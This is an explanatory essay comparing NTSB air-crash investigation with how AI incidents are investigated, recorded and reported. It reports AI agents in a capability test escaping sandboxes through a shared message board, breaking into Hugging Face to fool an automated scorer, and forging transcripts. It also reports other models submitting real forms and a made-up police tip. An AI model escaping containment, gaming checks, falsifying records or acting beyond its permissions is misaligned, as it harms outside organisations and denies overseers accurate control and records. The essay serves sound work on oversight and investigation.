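| Radar tracks | Aircraft within 500 feet of helicopters on two routes 5.6 times a month, 2018 to 2025 | Did not use the tracks to count close encounters until after the crash |
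| Receivers that log collision warnings in cockpits | About 15 urgent warnings a month near the airport, April 2023 to March 2025 | Did not actively monitor them before the crash |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Reviewers did not normally search them |
| Controllers at the airport | Route 4 was too close to the landing path, a concern they raised after a near collision in 2013 | Did not move the route |

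The first row alone is about 15,000 encounters in 39 months. Not all of them were near misses, and many were probably legal, because pilots may pass closer to another aircraft once they say they can see it. The FAA's reviewers may have found so little wrong partly because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and the rules themselves allowed aircraft to pass dangerously close.

The controllers also proposed marking the danger spots on the helicopter pilots' chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground, such as runway crossings. Its rules required a yearly review of the routes, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for the Washington chart.

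Other organisations missed the danger too. The Army had no programme to check its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that its pilots often flew above the limit. It also did not take part in the main system through which airlines and the FAA share safety data. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, did take part, but it had no access to the radar data on close encounters.

The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) begins with the FAA. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The statement also criticises the air traffic system's reliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving. It then turns to the helicopter crew, the tower and the Army. This is much closer to the broad account of causes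 RAND had wanted than a finding of pilot error would have been.

### Why the FAA could hardly have written that report

If the FAA had investigated the crash itself, its investigators would have had to accuse their own employer of drawing a dangerous route, ignoring its data and rejecting its controllers' advice. The agency could instead have written an accurate report that covered only the helicopter crew's well-documented mistakes. In the 1920s, the Commerce Department faced the same temptation to leave out its own failings. The FAA's conflict of interest is especially strong in air traffic control because, as Airways notes, it both runs and regulates the service.

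The FAA would also have had trouble getting its own staff to talk. Some told the NTSB that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One air traffic safety specialist refused to speak to investigators until her retirement was final, and then said she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. At the public hearing, the NTSB had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because it worried that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. Employees who fear retaliation are even less likely to confide in an investigator who works for the same managers.

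After the crash, the FAA studied helicopter routes at airports around the country, but the study left out Reagan National. The FAA told the NTSB in January 2026 that it had since analysed the airport's helicopter traffic in depth. The NTSB had not received that analysis when it finished its report.

FAA officials did admit at the hearing that they had missed the signs of danger, but they were being questioned by an outside body. The Transportation Department's inspector general had earlier criticised the agency over the 737 MAX. An inspector general is useful for auditing how an agency works, but doesn't have the NTSB's crash investigators and laboratories.

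### What becomes of the recommendations

The NTSB's 82 percent adoption rate is a good record for a body that cannot give orders, but it leaves out recommendations that are still open. It also counts a recommendation that the FAA adopts after 15 years the same as one it adopts in three days.

The argument over cockpit traffic displays is an example of the slower kind. Most aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives position reports and can warn the crew about nearby traffic. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In for certain air tours. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA declined to add any such requirement.

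The air tour rule would not have covered the American Airlines jet, but NTSB simulations suggest that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. Their existing equipment warned them about 20 seconds before impact and did not announce the other aircraft's position. The NTSB has now recommended ADS-B In for all aircraft that must have ADS-B Out.

In September 2026 the board rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (AVweb, *NTSB*). The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In, although it was reviewing helicopter routes in several cities and had ordered measures to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. Congress was also slow: the Senate had passed a bill in December 2025, but the following July the NTSB was still urging the two chambers to agree on a single version (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety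 Bill*).

The FAA should be free to refuse the NTSB's recommendations because it has to weigh the cost of fitting equipment to thousands of aircraft against other ways to spend the money on safety, and the NTSB does not. If the NTSB could write the rules, it would also have the same conflict of interest the Civil Aeronautics Board had. But keeping the jobs separate means a known danger can remain for years while the NTSB complains about it.

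### Can the President dismiss the investigators?

At least three of the NTSB's five members must have relevant professional qualifications. By law the President may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 President Trump fired the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, without explanation, according to Democracy Forward, which represents Brown in court. Brown sued, and the government argued that the limit on removing members was unconstitutional.

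In March 2026 the White House also fired Todd Inman, who had been the public face of the Washington investigation, saying it had received reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings. PBS reports that Inman, a Republican, denies the allegations and calls his removal a "political hit job". He was fired less than six weeks after the board voted on the collision, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection. Flying's *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired by White House* reports that aviation experts regard the two removals as unusual presidential interference.

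John DeLeeuw, a former American Airlines safety executive, joined the board that month, which brought it back to four members. Michael Graham, the new vice chairman, then announced that he would retire on 2 October. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that this would leave three members unless a replacement arrived first. The board needs at least three members to carry out its duties, so one more departure would prevent it from voting on the cause of a major crash.

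The legal protection against dismissal has become much weaker. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling a precedent from 1935. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. In *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), DLA Piper expects it to reach most independent regulatory agencies, but not the Federal Reserve.

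The case did not concern the NTSB, and lawyers could argue about whether the ruling applies to it. The board has less executive power than almost any regulator, but it can issue subpoenas and decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. Brown's case might have settled the question, but the judge put his claims about removal without cause on hold, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*. His separate claim of racial discrimination was awaiting a ruling. Until a court settles the question, a board member would be unwise to rely on the old protection against removal without cause.

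The firings have not visibly softened the board's work. It put the FAA first in its statement of probable cause nearly nine months after Brown's dismissal, and it publicly criticised the agency again in September 2026. But the effect of a threat of dismissal would be hard to detect, because it might only make a sentence in a report milder or leave a question unasked. Airlines can ignore the NTSB's recommendations, so the board depends on people believing that it found the real cause, whereas airlines have to obey the FAA even if they think it has bowed to political pressure.

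## Who investigates AI incidents, and what would an AI investigating board need?

AI has no counterpart to the NTSB, so after a serious incident the developer usually investigates itself and decides whether to invite anyone else. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text.

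### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. To pass a task, an agent had to use a particular weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

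Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a message in a shared system that the sandboxes used for installing software. Other agents found it, and about 1,200 of them eventually used the system as a message board to share ways to reach the internet and attack other companies' computers. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

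Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later the agents overloaded the shared system and it went down. Security staff repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board at the time. The FAA had a similar problem before the Washington collision. Its own controllers and data had pointed to the danger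 for years.

### Three outsiders and seven questions

OpenAI ran the main inquiry itself, with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of that work with unusual frankness in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

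The three researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They had planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

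The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems, which lasted until 19 July. The researchers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

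Even so, they changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. Keeping the solutions off the internet would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

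The researchers also list the limits of their investigation. They could not question the main model, which powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

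### How this differs from an NTSB investigation

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | OpenAI invited the researchers | The NTSB, under a legal duty |
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI and the researchers agreed on them; OpenAI set the dates | The NTSB |
| Power to obtain evidence | Requests | Subpoenas that a court can enforce |
| Time to final report | 28 days from the agreement | Usually 12 to 24 months |
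| Control over the text | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Parties check the factual reports but do not help write the final one |
| Evidence the public can see | Selected messages and up to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning | A public docket |
| Duty to answer recommendations | None | The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days |

OpenAI's power to remove text seems to have done little damage. The researchers report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. A bigger concern is that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write in a footnote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators had to deal with an uncooperative FAA after the Washington collision, but their future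 investigations didn't depend on an invitation from the FAA.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* independent, and asked for "NTSB-level access" instead. The objection to the word "independent" goes too far, since the researchers reached their own view of the agents' motives and were open about the weaknesses in their evidence. But the commenter is right that they depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

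The narrow scope did more harm than the redactions. In Washington, some of the NTSB's most useful findings concerned the FAA's failure to act on warnings. At OpenAI, the outsiders had no mandate to ask the equivalent question of why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, but its source is OpenAI's own report. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response and says it is still reviewing its procedures. In investigating itself, it has much the same conflict of interest as the FAA would have had in investigating its own helicopter route.

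The outsiders were fast, though, and speed matters because a report that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more. An AI investigating board would need to issue urgent warnings long before its final report, as the NTSB did six weeks after the Washington collision.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for digital systems. In May 2021, after hackers had entered federal agencies' networks through software made by SolarWinds, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. The board began in February 2022 with 15 members. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA, and others came from companies such as Google and Verizon.

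The board's members all had other jobs, and a review of any large technology company was likely to involve a member's employer, customer or competitor. The board also had no subpoena power, so it could only ask companies for evidence.

Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack. It instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and never reviewed SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security, which hosted the board, was a victim of that attack, so a full review would have had to examine how well the department had protected itself.

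The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined an attack from the previous year. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including email belonging to the US Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the theft of the key, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and corrected it only months later, after repeated questions from the board. A month after the report, Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security.

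A board without subpoena power can do good work when a company cooperates, as Microsoft did, but a company with more to hide could refuse. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so a memo was enough to stop its work.

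### Two bills for a new board

In 2024, before the Hugging Face breach, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, called for an agency to investigate AI incidents. The break-ins of 2026 gave lawmakers a more concrete reason to act.

Democratic Senator Ed Markey proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says the bill targets AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

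| | Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–25 | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in government | Inside Homeland Security | Independent | Inside CISA |
| Appointment | Homeland Security chose outside experts to sit with officials | President nominates five members, Senate confirms | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Required expertise | Cybersecurity | None in published summaries | None in published summaries |
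| Subpoena | No | Yes | Rules on access to information; no subpoena in published summaries |
| Trigger | Mostly a decision by the President or the Homeland Security Secretary | Major cyber incidents, especially in critical infrastructure | Majority vote of the board, under set criteria |
| Liability | No power to punish | No regulatory power; no legal protection in published summaries | Reviews may not assign civil or criminal liability |
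| Publication | Published three reports | Public findings and recommendations | Recommendations, with protection for sensitive material |

Markey's board would be much closer to the NTSB. ExecutiveGov reports that it could also examine near misses and breakdowns in regulation or in the response to an incident. A board inside CISA would struggle to examine those breakdowns, because CISA helps defend federal civilian networks and its own work may be in question after a serious attack. The NTSB spent eight years in the same department as the FAA before Congress decided to separate them completely.

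SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the five members of Markey's proposed board would need Senate confirmation. Because a statute would create the board, a memo could not abolish it. But after the Supreme Court's ruling in June, a President might still be able to dismiss its members without giving a reason.

Either board might have been able to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but neither bill clearly guarantees an investigation. Markey's bill covers incidents in private systems but emphasises critical infrastructure, which may not include a site for sharing AI models. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board's members could vote not to investigate. It would be safer to make an investigation compulsory whenever an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems without permission. The board could decide whether to investigate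 lesser cases.

Both bills also focus on cyber incidents. If an AI model gave many patients the same dangerous medical advice, or helped someone make a weapon, it isn't clear that either board could investigate. Congress could fix this by defining incidents according to the harm they cause or nearly cause.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would bar its board from declaring a company liable, but a victim's lawyer could still use the board's report in court. The law that covers the NTSB goes further by keeping the board's reports out of damages lawsuits, while allowing the investigators' factual reports. An AI board should have the same protection, because without it developers' lawyers will have good reason to keep engineers from speaking freely. The factual reports should still be allowed in court because victims need some way to prove what happened.

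A Lawfare article makes the strongest case for expertise. It proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members who know AI systems, model behaviour and agents well. The board would have subpoena power and publish its findings. Full-time members would remove some of the old cyber board's conflicts of interest. The staff would matter at least as much as the members, because five board members cannot examine training records and run experiments alone.

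### What would serve as a flight recorder?

An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. The regulator decides what they must store. Pilots can cut the power to a recorder, but they can't change a reading once it is stored.

An agent's transcript is the nearest equivalent. At OpenAI the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the outside researchers had to reconstruct when each action happened. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, often because a sandbox had reset. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, which did not appear in the main record of the message board.

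Some records were false because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. These forgeries were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. In his own summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. But the same technique could mislead an investigator, so an agent should never be able to access its own recorder.

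A useful recorder would therefore run on a separate system and store:

- the exact version of the model, its settings and its full instructions
- the agent's written reasoning, and every message it sent to or received from other agents
- each action, with its time and real result
- all traffic between the sandbox and other computers, so that investigators can check it against the transcript

Investigators also need the victim's records. OpenAI and Hugging Face established they were investigating the same attack partly by comparing stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. These companies cooperated, but a board with subpoena power could obtain records from both sides even if one refused.

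A developer must also keep the records long enough for investigators to collect them. After the door plug blew off the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running and recorded over the sound of the accident. A company responding to an attack may likewise wipe and rebuild its computers, as OpenAI did with machines the agents had compromised. This is often the right way to stop an attack, but it can erase evidence, so the law should require the company to copy the machines' data first whenever it can do so safely.

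Two bills in Congress deal with record-keeping. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve records (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026), but this helps only if the company was already recording the right things. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for AI agents, including tamper-proof logs of their actions. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards and that most organisations could ignore them. Flight recorders are useful partly because airlines must install them. Logging should also be mandatory in frontier developers' internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

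Recording every customer's use of AI in such detail would be much harder to justify, because people discuss their health, work and families with these systems. A sensible rule would require the fullest records where agents can act on other computers with little supervision, and would limit who may read those records.

### Can investigators run the incident again?

Air crash investigators can test parts and use simulators, but they cannot fly the same aircraft into the same accident again. AI investigators can come closer to repeating an incident if they have the model and a copy of its environment. They can run the model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time. For example, they could remove the impossible tasks and see whether agents still tried to escape.

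Testing the model would answer questions about causes that investigators cannot settle from a transcript. Wijk and colleagues think the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This fits the evidence, but they could not test it on the main model. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped break into another company. It has kept the model in restricted storage, so a public board could order tests on it in a secure laboratory.

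The results would still be uncertain, because two runs of the same model can differ. If an agent breaks out in one run in 1,000, investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. The Hugging Face attack also involved hundreds of agents responding to each other's messages, so a small early difference could change everything that followed. Investigators could probably estimate how often such an attack starts, but they would be unlikely to reproduce this one exactly.

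### Is a model's explanation evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. This record, called a chain of thought, is a bit like a cockpit voice recording because the model produces it during the event. In the Hugging Face case, it was some of the best evidence available. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", so investigators know that it had considered the problem. Another wrote that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

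But a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the model. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used a hint to reach an answer, but mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Investigators should check the written reasoning against the agent's actions and, where possible, against new runs of the model.

A model's later explanation of an incident is weaker evidence. A surviving pilot remembers at least part of the flight, but a new copy of a model normally has no memory of what another copy did. If investigators show it the transcript and ask why the agent acted that way, its answer is an interpretation of the transcript rather than testimony, though it may suggest something worth testing.

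The same caution applies when investigators use AI to read the evidence, which they will often have to do. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), so Wijk and colleagues gave most of that work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

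A public board should have models from several developers read the same evidence separately, and have its own staff check a random sample by hand. It should also pay for its own computing, so that it doesn't need free credits from the company it is investigating.

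## Do confidential reports of near misses prevent accidents?

An investigating board usually starts work after a crash. A near miss can reveal the same danger earlier, but only if the people involved report it and the warning reaches others who face the same risk. The United States built a national system to collect and share these reports after a warning had failed to spread.

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to pass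 the details to pilots at other airlines.

### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA began its own reporting programme in spring 1975, but a pilot who admitted breaking a rule was confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. The FAA decided it would learn more if someone else received the reports, and chose NASA, which had researchers who studied human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

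Anyone can file a report, including mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers. The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report, so it can't later tell anyone who the reporter was.

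When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for part of the taxiway. NASA cannot order anyone to make such changes.

### What a pilot gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives reporters two kinds of protection. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for reports that could identify someone or use the reports to punish people. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller, it can still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This second protection has four conditions:

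- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names. The protection therefore covers near misses but not mistakes that led to accidents.

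The original waiver was more generous. In 1979 the FAA narrowed it to roughly the present terms, and critics told Congress that fewer people would report. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. More flights and online forms account for some of the growth, but the narrower waiver didn't discourage reporting for long.

### From single reports to shared data

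Airline employees can also report to their own company through an Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews the reports and generally prefers retraining to punishment. These programmes depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it, so many airlines also collect recorder data from ordinary flights and search it for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep.

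One airline may see a particular problem only once or twice. Since 2007, a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has combined employee reports and flight data from many airlines with the FAA's own records. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the data. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry average without seeing a named competitor's figures. The FAA agrees not to use the shared data for punishment.

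The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides what to do about the dangers that emerge. The FAA and the industry set it up in the late 1990s, with members from airlines, manufacturers, unions and government. Its experts began by breaking past crashes into chains of events. They looked for changes that would have interrupted each chain and scored them by likely benefit and cost. Airlines adopted many of the best ones voluntarily, and the FAA made some compulsory. As crashes became rarer, the team turned to the shared data to find dangers that had not yet killed anyone.

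CAST's members run the airlines and factories where changes have to happen, so they can make those changes, which NASA's system cannot do. But the companies that would pay for an expensive remedy also help decide whether to recommend it. Sharing data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for the right danger, and the FAA failed to heed years of warnings before the 2025 Washington collision.

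### What the numbers can and cannot prove

The FAA says that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the drop partly to CAST's work and partly to new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. Judging by the MIT figures, the worldwide risk fell by about two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–17, including in many countries with nothing like CAST. The FAA's figure also depends on the choice of years, since the period ended just before a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009.

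The evidence for NASA's system has a similar problem. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It says its reports contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, and to the development of collision-warning equipment. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, so nobody can say how many later crews were saved by that equipment and how many by better reporting.

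The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because people choose whether to file them. NASA warns that near collisions may look more common in one area only because pilots there know more about the reporting system. It treats its count of any type of event as a minimum. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't show whether each flight was safer. When reports to a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell, the foundation thought flying might have become safer, but also warned that employees might have reported less (AIN, 2025).

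There is good evidence that reports lead people to fix particular hazards, such as misleading charts and confusing airport markings. It seems very likely that some of those fixes prevented crashes, but nobody knows how much of the overall fall in deaths they explain.

### An exchange for AI companies

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example to learn from. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised.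 They would also have to report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying the agent believed it was in a simulation.

Members would have several deadlines:

- tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate
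- give an update on repairs within 90 days

SAFE is less like NASA's system than its supporters suggest. NASA works mainly from what people write and say, although an Nvidia vice president told Axios that investigators in its programme can use data from flight recorders. SAFE would require members to preserve an agent's instructions and actions, which makes it more like an airline's flight-data programme combined with a private investigating board. Its reports would also come from organisations, whereas most of NASA's come from individuals.

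SAFE offers no legal protection. Pilots trust NASA's system partly because the FAA has promised not to use the reports, and an industry group cannot make that promise for a regulator or a court. A company that publishes a report after 30 days might also give someone facts to use in a lawsuit against it. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but the draft was only a week old and no one had yet been required to report anything embarrassing under it.

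### The federal definitions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The official terms are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives both definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. A near miss falls short of that but creates "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident.

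Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the government needed a new category because a computer is the target in an ordinary cyber incident, whereas the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, so the attack would not normally count as a control incident. This distinction makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but a victim may not care where the instructions came from.

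Companies should preserve the evidence, notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and make any reports the law requires. They can then share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. NIST is a reasonable counterpart to NASA because it writes standards and cannot punish a developer. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review new models before release. If Congress passed it, the NSA would be a worse counterpart, because a developer might hesitate to describe a near miss to the agency reviewing its next product.

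The National Law Review article notes that the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer out of court. It advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible advice for a client, but it could keep the frankest accounts from other developers who need them.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the guidance for addressing the laboratories but neglecting the organisations their agents reach. Its author helps run a security company that could profit from those organisations' worries, but the criticism is fair because, by the author's count, about half of the recent incidents reached an outside party.

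### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported but sets no fixed deadline. The act's voluntary code of practice does set deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days after a developer learns of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

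| Scheme | What it covers | Main deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | Anything that may affect aviation safety | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Yes |
| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information and continued probing by AI systems | Four business days | Some |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents in training and testing | None for voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA | Yes, voluntarily |
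| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code | No |
| California | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | One kind |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | One kind |

Under the exception in the two state laws, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise, the compulsory schemes mostly require reports only after serious harm, when NASA's protection no longer applies.

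That division makes some sense. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separate formal reports to an authority from a continuing exchange of safety information meant for learning and prevention. It is easy to justify fining a company for failing to report a death, but it would be much harder to fairly fine one for failing to report every odd thing an agent nearly did, because the company would have to guess which odd things counted.

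### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed two cases that neither these laws nor the voluntary schemes cover. Both happened while the company was testing its Claude models on the live internet.

In the first, a research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted the real form instead, after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The State Department received 20 visa applications this way but processed none.

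In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached homicide investigators.

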